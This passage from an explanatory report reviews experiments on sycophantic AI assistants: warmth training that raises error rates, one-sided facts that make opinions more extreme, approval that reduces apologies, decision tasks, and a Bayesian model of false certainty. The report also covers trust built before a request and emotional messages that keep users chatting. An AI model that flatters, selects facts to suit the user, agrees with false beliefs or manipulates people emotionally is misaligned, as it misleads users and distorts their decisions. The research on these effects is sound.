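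People may also like a warm assistant without doing what it tells them. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. People rated humanlike AI agents more highly but were more likely to obey ones that sounded robotic. This is another reason not to measure influence by how much people like an assistant.

Making a chatbot warmer can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite thousands of chatbot replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

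The original models had error rates of between 4% and 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was larger when users were sad or mistaken:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors from warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
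| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

Training itself probably did not cause the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. Most of the warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem. Instructing models to be warm, instead of training them to be, had smaller and less consistent effects.

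The study used models that are now well behind the best available, and newer training methods may combine warmth with accuracy better. It also measured only the models' answers, not whether users trusted them. But it suggests that the tactics people notice may come with others they miss. For example, a sad user can see that the assistant is being kind, but may not realise that it is also more likely to be wrong.

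### What happens over months

Almost all of this evidence comes from single sessions. Conversations in Sun and Wang's experiment lasted 5.8 minutes on average, and Carro's participants spent less than half an hour on the whole task. Ryu and colleagues say the long-term effects of different response styles remain unknown. The eight-week study by Velez and colleagues tested covert arguments against people's views, not flattery.

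Over time, the soup seller might learn to discount the assistant's praise, or she might stop noticing it and find candid advice harsh by comparison. About 1.4% of the discussion that Noshin and colleagues studied raised concerns about addiction, but forum posts can't show how common addiction is or how people's judgement changes.

Researchers could test whether people learn to discount flattery by randomly assigning them to a flattering or a candid assistant for several months and regularly asking them to judge plans with known flaws. The test would need to include agreement without compliments, since people seem least likely to learn to discount what they don't notice. Researchers would also need to keep the model the same throughout. Outside an experiment, developers update their assistants, so a user who has learned how much to discount one version's praise may discount the next version's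 by too much or too little.

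## What sycophantic assistants do to beliefs and decisions

Three sets of experiments have measured how sycophantic assistants affect their users, and the results seem to conflict. In one set, sycophantic chatbots made people's political opinions more extreme. In another, they made people more confident that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to apologise. But in the third, people who consulted a sycophantic assistant moved away from what they were first inclined to do.

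Much of the conflict between the experiments comes from what the researchers compared the assistants with. The results on flattery are more consistent, and compliments seem to matter less than what the assistant tells people about the question or leaves out.

### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the methods. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with one of four versions of GPT-4o. One version was told to validate the participant's views on gun control, another was told to question them, and a third discussed gun control without special instructions. The fourth, for the control group, talked about owning cats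 and dogs. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were.

The researchers studied extremity, which is how far an opinion is from neutral in either direction. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that, compared with the control group, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot became 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. The disagreeable chatbot made people 2.28 points less extreme. Across the experiments, disagreeable chatbots also lowered certainty.

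These changes are small. On a 100-point scale, someone who rated her support for gun control at 80 would move to about 83. In experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, chatbots that argued for a set position moved political opinions by 8 points or more. The comparison is a little unfair because someone who already holds a strong view has less room to move in the same direction.

The version without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity, which surprised the researchers. Iyer takes this to mean that the default model did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot. Or it might have been somewhat sycophantic but given people enough balancing information to offset this.

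The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Overall, Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots also made participants more likely to think they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This resembles the 1997 result in which empty praise from a computer improved people's opinions of their own performance. Participants also thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, even though the researchers had told both which side to take.

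### Facts or validation?

A sycophantic chatbot usually tells people that their views are reasonable and gives them facts that support those views. The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the two. The sycophantic chatbots either gave facts or only validated the participant, and the disagreeable ones either gave facts or only disagreed. The researchers used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to check that the results did not depend on one company's model.

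For example, one sycophantic chatbot might tell a supporter of gun control that states with stricter laws have fewer gun deaths. Another might tell her only that her concern makes sense and that she has clearly thought about the issue.

When the chatbots gave facts, people who talked to a sycophantic one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to a disagreeable one. Iyer reports no such difference when the chatbots gave no facts. The researchers concluded that one-sided facts caused the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, and that validation caused their enjoyment.

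This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether flattery itself changes beliefs, and it suggests that flattery has little effect on political opinions. But the whole effect of sycophancy was only a few points, so the test could easily have missed a small effect from validation. People also form their views on gun control over many years, and flattery may have more influence on newer beliefs, such as someone's opinion of a business plan she wrote last week.

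Validation could still matter indirectly. People in these experiments consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones, and someone who enjoys using a chatbot will probably see more of its one-sided facts.

One-sided facts may also take very little skill to produce. A model can choose them by following the user's lead, without planning or trying to persuade. Choosing facts this way is closer to agreement, a crude tactic, than to the carefully built arguments that persuasion thresholds seem designed to cover.

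### How often assistants take the user's side

The second set of experiments is about quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first used three collections of messages to measure how often 11 leading models approve of what users have done or plan to do.

| Messages | Number | Models' approval | Human approval |
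|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 48% above the human rate | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose authors readers had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | 47% | Not reported |

The best-known result from this work is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% appears to be an average gap in percentage points (48, 51 and 47 average about 49) rather than a ratio. Human approval of the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers picked posts whose authors had lost the vote, and no percentage increase can turn zero into 51%.

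The approval rates also leave out replies that took no clear side. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 general requests for advice. The results show that models usually approve when they give a verdict, but not that they approve of half of everything people tell them.

### Effects on people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then tested how this approval affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong. They read one reply that either affirmed what they had done or sided with the Reddit readers. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

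Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they were, and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows how the group that received sycophantic replies differed from the other group.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
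| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live conversations, which most resemble ordinary use. Participants there may have been harder to persuade because they remembered the quarrel and had already made up their minds. But a shift of a full point on a seven-point scale after one conversation is still large compared with the shifts in political opinions.

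The researchers also looked at letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. In these letters, 50% of people who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Apologising in a letter to an imagined friend is not the same as apologising to a real one, but it is closer to behaviour than a rating is.

Participants also rated sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted the sycophantic model somewhat more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions.

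The first experiment tested tone separately by making half of the replies warm and humanlike and the other half neutral and machinelike. Tone made no detectable difference to whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement influenced them just as much.

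This result points in the same direction as the one on gun control, although warmth is not quite the same as flattery or emotional mirroring. The verdict that people had done nothing wrong is what affected them. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

Agreement seems powerful in personal disputes. A chatbot needs no evidence or skill to tell someone that her behaviour was reasonable, and she may have few facts to check that verdict against.

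### What a disapproving comparison can't show

The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral group. The comparison chatbot disapproved of what participants had done. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that it was instructed to be critical but polite. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effect of being told you were right with the effect of being told you were wrong.

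The researchers had no group that talked to nobody, so they couldn't tell how much of the gap between the sycophantic and critical chatbots came from sycophancy. Suppose people who talk to nobody rate themselves 4.5 out of 7 for being in the right. If a sycophantic chatbot raises this to 5 and a critical one lowers it to 4, sycophancy accounts for only half of the one-point gap. The researchers did try neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

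The findings are also limited because the participants were Americans and, apart from the letters, the researchers measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

In a follow-up, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people hold a similar live conversation about a real conflict, all with a sycophantic chatbot (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2026). For some, a banner above the chat warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered trust in the chatbot, but it did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The study could not rule out that the warning slightly reduced how right people felt, by up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

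This supports the earlier evidence that people can notice sycophancy without discounting it. But it does not replicate the main result, because no group talked to a chatbot without sycophantic instructions. The researchers also instructed the chatbot not to suggest any action, such as apologising, unless the user asked about it, so it influenced people partly by leaving things out, as the soup seller's assistant did.

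### Thirty decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested a much wider range of questions and included a group that did not talk to an AI. They recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each of them 10 tasks, chosen at random from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing money between savings and a stock market fund, working out a tax bill, and deciding how much to give a stranger. Money was at stake in 24 of the 30 tasks.

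For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards giving the stranger little or a lot. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide straight away, talk to an ordinary assistant first, or talk to a more sycophantic one first. The two assistants had the same instructions, except that the sycophantic one was also told to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Conversations lasted about three minutes.

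Even the ordinary assistant was sycophantic. The researchers listed 201 considerations that might come up, such as the boredom of a repetitive job, and had another AI model record which ones each assistant mentioned. They checked a sample of the model's ratings against human ratings. The ordinary assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration if it supported the participant's leaning. Of the considerations it raised, 62% were on the participant's side, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. The ordinary assistant also agreed with people and flattered them, on average, in each of the 30 tasks.

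To measure the effect on decisions, the researchers compared people who had leaned towards a high choice with those who had leaned towards a low one. Without a conversation, the first group's final choices were 1.03 standard deviations higher on average. If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour, this gap should grow.

Talking to the ordinary assistant narrowed the gap between the choices of people who leaned high and those who leaned low by about 0.22 standard deviations, from 1.03 to 0.81. People who leaned high chose 0.11 lower than they otherwise would have, and people who leaned low chose 0.10 higher. The more sycophantic assistant narrowed the gap by only 0.03, which could easily be chance.

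The ordinary assistant narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the individual estimates were imprecise, and only 10 of them passed even a lenient statistical test. The clearest exception was a question about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, where the gap widened. The researchers found no reliable difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with a correct answer and matters of preference.

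The researchers described the experiment to 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would widen the gap. Only six predicted the actual result, which was that the assistant narrowed the gap even though sycophancy itself had the opposite effect.

### Why sycophantic advice can still inform people

Conlon and Schwardmann think the assistant's information outweighed its sycophancy. In one conversation, a participant was leaning towards signing up for many paid counting jobs. The assistant agreed that this could increase her earnings, but added, "Just be careful not to overcommit", and explained that repetitive work often takes longer than people expect. The reply was supportive but also raised a problem she might not have thought of.

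They suggest three reasons why such information might win out. First, people have usually thought more about the case for what they already want to do, so a point against it is more likely to be new to them. Second, a little flattery may make them more willing to listen to that point. Third, users may know that assistants are agreeable and discount their agreement, as an employer might discount a good grade from a school that gives everyone good grades.

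The data support the general idea better than they support any one of these reasons. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the ordinary assistant. They also became more certain that they had decided well, both on those tasks and on matters of preference.

Other explanations fit less well. If people had reacted against obvious flattery, the more sycophantic assistant should have moved them further from their leanings, but it moved them less. If they had only needed time to think, what the assistant said would not have mattered. If the conversations had only made their choices more random, their answers would not have become more accurate.

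The researchers also compared how well three parts of sycophancy predicted the effect on decisions. The share of supporting considerations predicted it best, and flattery predicted it worst. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the researchers did not vary flattery separately, and an assistant that flatters more also tends to give more one-sided advice. But the result is consistent with those on politics and quarrels.

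The more sycophantic assistant made people more certain of their choices than the ordinary assistant did, but improved their accuracy less. Batista and Griffiths offer a Bayesian explanation of how agreement can make people more certain without bringing them closer to the truth.

### How far the result extends

The experiment may understate the danger in some settings. Few people have much pride invested in estimating a stranger's tax bill, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects where a person's identity or ego is involved. The stakes were also small, with typical bonuses of a few dollars. Participants earned extra if their conversations were engaged and on topic, so they may have paid more attention to the assistant's warnings than someone chatting at home.

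The assistants seem to have been fairly typical. The researchers sent the opening message from each task, once for each leaning, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less one-sided than the ordinary assistant in the experiment, and none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version. Models had shown no significant trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

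People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than people who used it less. They may have learned to discount agreement, or they may have been better at getting useful information from an assistant. Participants who said they worried about sycophancy were no different from the rest.

### Three weeks of advice

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Three groups discussed topics such as relationships, careers and habits every other day with an assistant that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, and a fourth group used no assistant. The neutral version offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Including this version makes the trial especially useful alongside the experiments on quarrels.

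People who used the sycophantic assistant felt more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who used the neutral one. They also did not become significantly more likely than the neutral group to rate themselves as better than the average person. Certainty did not grow over the three weeks.

In another experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict once with a sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more than those who used a neutral one, and were no worse at considering the other person's perspective. This does not contradict Cheng and colleagues, who asked whether people thought they were right and would apologise, but it suggests that some of the gap they found came from the critical chatbot.

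The trial did find that people with the sycophantic assistant became more inclined than those with the neutral one to take personal problems to the assistant rather than to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. After each conversation, they reported stronger intentions to act on the assistant's advice.

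That last result matters for a persuasion threshold. If sycophancy makes people more willing to follow an assistant, it could increase the effect of any bad advice the assistant later gives, even if the sycophancy changes few beliefs. But the study measured only intentions, and it is hard to tell whether people were following the assistant or doing what they already wanted with its approval.

The trial was longer than the other experiments but still artificial in some ways. The researchers chose the assistant and the list of topics, and the assistant had no memory of previous conversations.

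### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main comparisons. A plus sign means that people moved further towards the view or choice they already favoured.

| Sycophantic assistant | Compared with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to validate political views | A chat about pets | Extremity | +2.68 percentage points |
| Told to validate political views | A disagreeable chatbot | Extremity | +4.96 percentage points |
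| Told to approve of the user's conduct | A disapproving chatbot | Feeling in the right | +1.04 points out of 7 |
| Told to affirm personal views, for three weeks | A neutral assistant | Certainty | No significant difference |
| Ordinary assistant | No conversation | Choices in 30 tasks | −0.22 standard deviations |
| Told to build confidence | No conversation | Choices in 30 tasks | −0.03 standard deviations, not significant |
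| Told to build confidence | Ordinary assistant | Choices in 30 tasks | +0.18 standard deviations |

The first two rows come from the same people talking to the same sycophantic chatbot. The effect nearly doubles when the comparison is with the disagreeable chatbot, because that chatbot moved people the other way. The comparison also matters in the last two rows. The more sycophantic assistant looks harmless compared with no conversation, but not compared with an ordinary assistant, which would have told people more.

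The studies also differ in whether the researchers instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic. In the political experiments, the default chatbot had no significant effect on extremity, and in the 30 tasks the ordinary assistant moved people away from their leanings. Extra sycophancy did harm mainly by cancelling out a useful effect. Ordinary models may do more harm in quarrels, though. Cheng and colleagues found that their sycophantic chatbot approved of users' conduct about as often as leading products do without special instructions.

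The topic may therefore matter as much as the instructions. An assistant has many facts to mention about investments or counting jobs, and some will go against what the user wants. When a user describes a quarrel, the assistant usually hears only one side. Unless it asks about the other person, it has little to add except a judgment about who is right.

Financial incentives may also matter. Someone who loses a bonus for misjudging a tax bill has a reason to listen to bad news, while someone who wrongly thinks he won an argument may face no immediate consequences. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much incentives contribute.

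The choice of comparison also helps to explain which assistants users prefer. People liked sycophantic assistants better than critical ones, and when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Yet the participants in the 30 tasks found the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary one was already agreeable, so it may have given them as much agreement as they wanted. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a November study of everyday tasks, notes in its review of earlier work that more agreement does not always lead to more trust, and that the effect depends on the task and on how the assistant expresses agreement.

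The soup seller's case has something in common with all three sets of experiments. Her decision was financial, but it was also about her own plan, so criticism of the plan might have felt like criticism of her. Her assistant never mentioned cancellations, so it was more like the chatbots that gave one-sided facts than the ordinary assistant that warned about overcommitting. An assistant that praised her just as warmly but asked how many customers would cancel might have helped her more than having no assistant.

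Neither assistant in the 30 tasks made people's choices more extreme than they would have been without generative AI, which is Google DeepMind's baseline. But the more sycophantic assistant eliminated about 85% of the movement away from people's initial leanings that occurred with the ordinary assistant (0.18 out of 0.22). A test that compared the sycophantic assistant only with no AI would not have shown this.

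## Strengthening a belief versus steering it

Experiments on persuasion usually measure how far people move towards a position chosen in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, gave their models a side to argue on each political issue and measured movement towards that side. A sycophantic assistant has no side, so it might tell the soup seller that there is strong demand for soup from offices, then tell her sceptical brother that he is right to worry about her savings. Both would end up surer of what they already thought.

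Strengthening a belief someone already holds isn't persuasion if persuasion means bringing people round to a view the persuader has picked. But several thresholds refer to changes in beliefs or behaviour, and going from fairly sure to nearly certain is a change in belief that can also affect behaviour. It therefore helps to distinguish directed influence, which pushes everyone towards the same position, from undirected influence, which pushes each person further towards the one they already favour.

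Influence doesn't seem to require an intention to persuade. When Costello and colleagues told one version of their AI to give relevant facts without trying to persuade anyone, belief in conspiracy theories fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the usual version (10.9). But the facts about a false conspiracy theory mostly count against it no matter who is asking, whereas a sycophantic assistant picks facts to suit each user.

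### How a rational user goes wrong

Batista and Griffiths model a user who reasons perfectly except that she wrongly believes the assistant chooses its evidence impartially. She is considering several hypotheses and has already seen some data, d₀. Her belief in a hypothesis h is written p(h | d₀), the probability of h given that data. Each round of conversation has three steps:

1. She tells the assistant one hypothesis, h*, which she picks with a probability equal to her belief in it. If she is 60% sure that her plan will work, there is a 60% chance that she says so.
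2. The assistant replies with a new piece of data, d₁. An impartial assistant draws it from the world as it really is. A sycophantic one draws it from p(d | h*), the data one would expect to see if her hypothesis were true.
3. She updates her belief in every hypothesis using Bayes' rule:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) ÷ D, where D = Σ p(d₁ | h′) × p(h′ | d₀)

D adds up, over all the hypotheses h′, how likely she thought this piece of data was.

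Over many rounds with an impartial assistant, a user increasingly favors the hypothesis that best predicts the data. If the true hypothesis is among those she is considering, her belief in it approaches 1.

To see what happens with a sycophantic assistant, take the average of her new belief over everything she might say and hear. The assistant's chance of producing d₁ is Σ p(d₁ | h*) × p(h* | d₀), which adds up the same terms as D. Multiplying her new belief by this chance therefore cancels D:

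average new belief = Σ [p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) ÷ D] × D = p(h | d₀) × Σ p(d₁ | h) = p(h | d₀)

The sums run over every possible d₁, and the last step works because the probabilities of all the possible data add up to 1. On average, her belief is the same as before she asked. This is so whatever the truth is, because the truth doesn't appear in the calculation.

For example, suppose 150 people are each 60% sure their plans will work. The assistant gives each person one piece of news, which has a two-thirds chance of being good if the plan will work and a one-third chance if it won't. Ninety people say their plans will work, and a sycophantic assistant gives 60 of them good news and 30 bad. The other 60 say theirs won't, and it gives 20 of them good news and 40 bad. The 80 people who get good news become 75% sure, the 70 who get bad news become about 43% sure, and the average stays at 60%. With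 an impartial assistant, the average would have risen to 64% if all the plans were going to work and fallen to 54% if none were.

After enough rounds, about 90 of these people would be nearly certain that their plans will work and about 60 would be nearly certain that they won't, whatever the truth. They would all feel well informed even though the group had learned nothing.

Chandra and colleagues found a similar split in their simulations, where users started at even odds about a true claim. When the chatbot agreed automatically in every reply, half of the users who trusted it became at least 99% sure that the claim was false, even though nobody had programmed it to convince them of anything. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, instead of tailoring it to the user, misled trusting users less often because its replies did not depend on what they said.

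### A worked example

In Batista and Griffiths's model, the user sometimes argues against her own leaning, and the assistant sometimes gives her bad news. But a real enthusiast may always argue for her plan, and a very sycophantic assistant may always support it.

Suppose the soup seller starts 60% sure that the plan is sound, which is odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The assistant then gives her three points in favour of it. Her final belief depends on how much more likely she thinks each point was to come up if the plan is sound than if it isn't.

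| How she treats each point | Odds after three points | Final belief |
|---|---|---|
| As impartial evidence, twice as likely if the plan is sound | 1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12 | 0.92 |
| As partly biased, 1.5 times as likely | 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.1 | 0.84 |
| As automatic agreement, equally likely either way | 1.5 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.5 | 0.60 |

If the assistant always agrees, the last row is correct. She would have heard three supportive points about a hopeless plan too, so they are not evidence for or against hers.

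The increase can change what she does even though she hasn't switched sides. Suppose she would gain $10,000 if the plan worked and lose $20,000 if it failed. Investing makes sense only if the chance of success is above two thirds. At 60% she should keep her money, but at 84% or 92% she would invest. If the true chance is still 60%, she loses $2,000 on average.

Partial discounting is therefore not enough to protect her in this example. Chandra and colleagues also found that, for users who knew about sycophancy, the risk of false certainty fell once the chatbot agreed automatically in about 60% or more of its replies, because they could then tell what it was doing. These users were more easily misled by a chatbot that picked convenient true facts than by one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to spot.

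### The number game

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants see three numbers, 2-4-6, and try to work out the rule behind them. Many people guess something like "numbers that go up by 2". In this version, the rule was that all three numbers were even.

In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it. An assistant based on GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence. For someone who guessed "up by 2", a confirming assistant might show 8-10-12, and a disconfirming one might show 2-8-14. A third version showed even numbers from a random list, whatever the guess. The default version had no instructions about how to choose sequences.

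| Assistant | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default assistant behaved much like the one told to confirm people's guesses. People who used it were about a fifth as likely to find the rule as people who saw random even numbers, and they became more confident. Every sequence the confirming assistant gave obeyed the real rule, so true examples misled its users.

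The researchers told a fifth version to validate people's thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but didn't tell it how to choose sequences. Of its users, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the default assistant. With only about 100 people per group, the difference could easily be chance. Still, there is no sign that adding praise made discovery harder, and the choice of examples seems to have mattered more.

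Some of the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The difference in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming assistants was not statistically significant. About 16% of the people who saw random numbers gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those with the confirming assistant, so the groups may have ended up less alike than they began. The default assistant may have picked matching examples because it interpreted the guess as a request for them, rather than to please the user. The puzzle was also abstract, with little at stake.

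### When reinforcement fails

Experiments on politics give the model less support. Sevi and Mekik, in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, had GPT-4 reinforce, challenge or engage neutrally with people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. GPT-4 lowered people's confidence by about 4 points on average, and lowered it more reliably than it raised it. A related preprint, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, reports no evidence of strengthening among 1,968 participants, and reports that the loss of confidence lasted up to 21 days.

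Arithmetic may explain part of this. Someone who is 95% sure has odds of 19 to 1. Evidence that doubles those odds raises her belief by only 2.4 points, to 97.4%, while equally strong evidence against her view lowers it by 4.5 points, to 90.5%. She is also more likely to have heard the supporting arguments already, and a rational user shouldn't count the same evidence twice. But this still predicts a small increase in certainty, and Rathje and colleagues found that a sycophantic chatbot made people more certain about politics.

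Sycophancy may also have less effect when people are looking up facts. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) had people research issues that concerned British voters. Telling the chatbots to use sycophantic or persuasive techniques made no difference to the beliefs people formed.

The soup seller, whose belief is new and only moderately firm, is more like the people in the number game than the people in these political experiments.

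### Reinforcement that suits somebody

When an assistant agrees with everyone, no one in particular benefits from which way people's beliefs shift. The developer may gain if users come back, but it gains equally from believers and sceptics.

An assistant that only agrees with people can still steer them if somebody chooses its audience. Suppose a company that sells commercial kitchen equipment offers a free planning assistant to people who have looked at its ovens. Most of them already want to start a food business, so the assistant would push most of them towards buying an oven just by agreeing with them. It wouldn't need to argue for anything, and each conversation would look like ordinary sycophancy.

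Some evidence suggests that influence works best on people who already lean towards the view being promoted. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which AI summaries of historical events with a conservative slant made readers' opinions more conservative overall, but mostly among those who already leaned conservative. The petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern. In both experiments, though, the AI's output favoured one side. Researchers have yet to test what happens when an operator only picks the audience and lets the assistant agree with it.

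### Rapport first, steering later

Flattery could also prepare a person for directed influence. An assistant might spend weeks agreeing with her, then use the trust it has built to recommend something she had no leaning towards. In that case, a test of the flattery alone would miss its main effect.

Romance scammers, for example, befriend people for weeks or months before they mention an investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested a similar approach with a harmless app. They told 22 participants that they would be texting two people for a week, but one of the two was an AI agent. Both partners had instructions to be friendly and attentive. On the seventh day, each asked the participant to install the app. About 46% of participants (roughly 10 people) did so for the AI and 18% (roughly 4) for the human. Participants also reported trusting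 the AI more.

This shows that an AI can build trust and then get people to do something small. It doesn't show that the trust was the reason, because everyone who received the request had already had a week of friendly conversation. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game. Installing a free app risks far less than investing savings, and participants thought they were texting a person, so the result may not apply to higher-stakes requests or to an assistant that people know is an AI.

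Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, provide evidence about the first stage from a much larger study. They altered a model's internal activity to make it either seek a relationship with the user, for instance by showing humour and simulated emotion, or avoid one. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version every weekday. On 100-point scales, people with a relationship-seeking version were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and scored almost 3 points higher for reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice.

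However, these versions' lead in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth session. Moderately relationship-seeking models also produced more attachment than the most intense ones, so restraint might be more effective for steering people than constant gushing. Kirk and colleagues measured attachment, wellbeing and views of AI, but not whether the model could use the relationship to persuade people.

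There is little evidence about later steering, and some of it suggests that steering is difficult. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a covert chatbot that barely moved people's political attitudes, even though they had eight weeks to become familiar with it. The study did not test whether winning people's affection first would have helped.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found that companion apps often use emotional messages when users try to leave, which keeps them chatting for longer. The study attributes this effect to curiosity and to users' urge to push back against manipulation, rather than to trust built up beforehand.

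Shopping assistants could exploit trust too. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested the promotion of sponsored eBooks, but only in a single session. According to the paper, repeated use could make such promotion more effective or make people more suspicious.

A direct test would randomly assign people to a flattering or a neutral assistant for several weeks. Both assistants would then give an identically worded recommendation on a question where the participants had no prior leaning. Any difference in how many people followed it would measure the effect of the earlier flattery.

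### Why the average can miss it

A standard persuasion test can also miss undirected influence, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose four people rate their support for a new law from 0 to 100. A persuader who argues for the law raises everyone's rating by 10 points, while a sycophantic assistant moves each rating 10 points further from the middle.

| Person | Before | After the persuader | After the sycophantic assistant |
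|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| Ben | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| Cara | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Dev | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Gap between opponents and supporters | 30 | 30 | 50 |

The persuader and the sycophantic assistant both changed every rating by 10 points. The persuader moved the average by 10 points and left the gap between the two sides unchanged, while the sycophantic assistant changed the gap but not the average.

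How much the average misses depends on how many participants lean each way. If everyone moves by the same amount toward the side they already favour, the average changes by that amount multiplied by the difference between the share who lean in favour and the share who lean against. With a 10-point push and an evenly split group, the change is 10 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. If 80% lean in favour and 20% lean against, it is 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 points.

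A test on a divisive political question could therefore miss almost all sycophancy, while a test in which people brought their own business plans would detect most of it, because few people draw up plans they expect to fail. Similarly, the kitchen-equipment company's assistant might look harmless when tested on a representative sample of the public but still have a large effect on the company's customers.

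Small influences on opinion can add up across a population when they consistently push in the same direction. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulated a social network in which 60% of users passed their messages through an AI with a slight lean on topics such as abortion. The average opinion always moved in the direction of the AI's lean, by up to 8.9 times the original bias, because users went on to influence one another. Influence with no consistent direction can still drive people apart without changing the average opinion.

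*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models moved people when told to argue a side, but that ordinary informational conversations did not detectably move them towards the model's own political position. This is good evidence that ordinary conversation doesn't steer people in a particular direction, but it leaves largely open whether conservatives and liberals each became surer of their own views.

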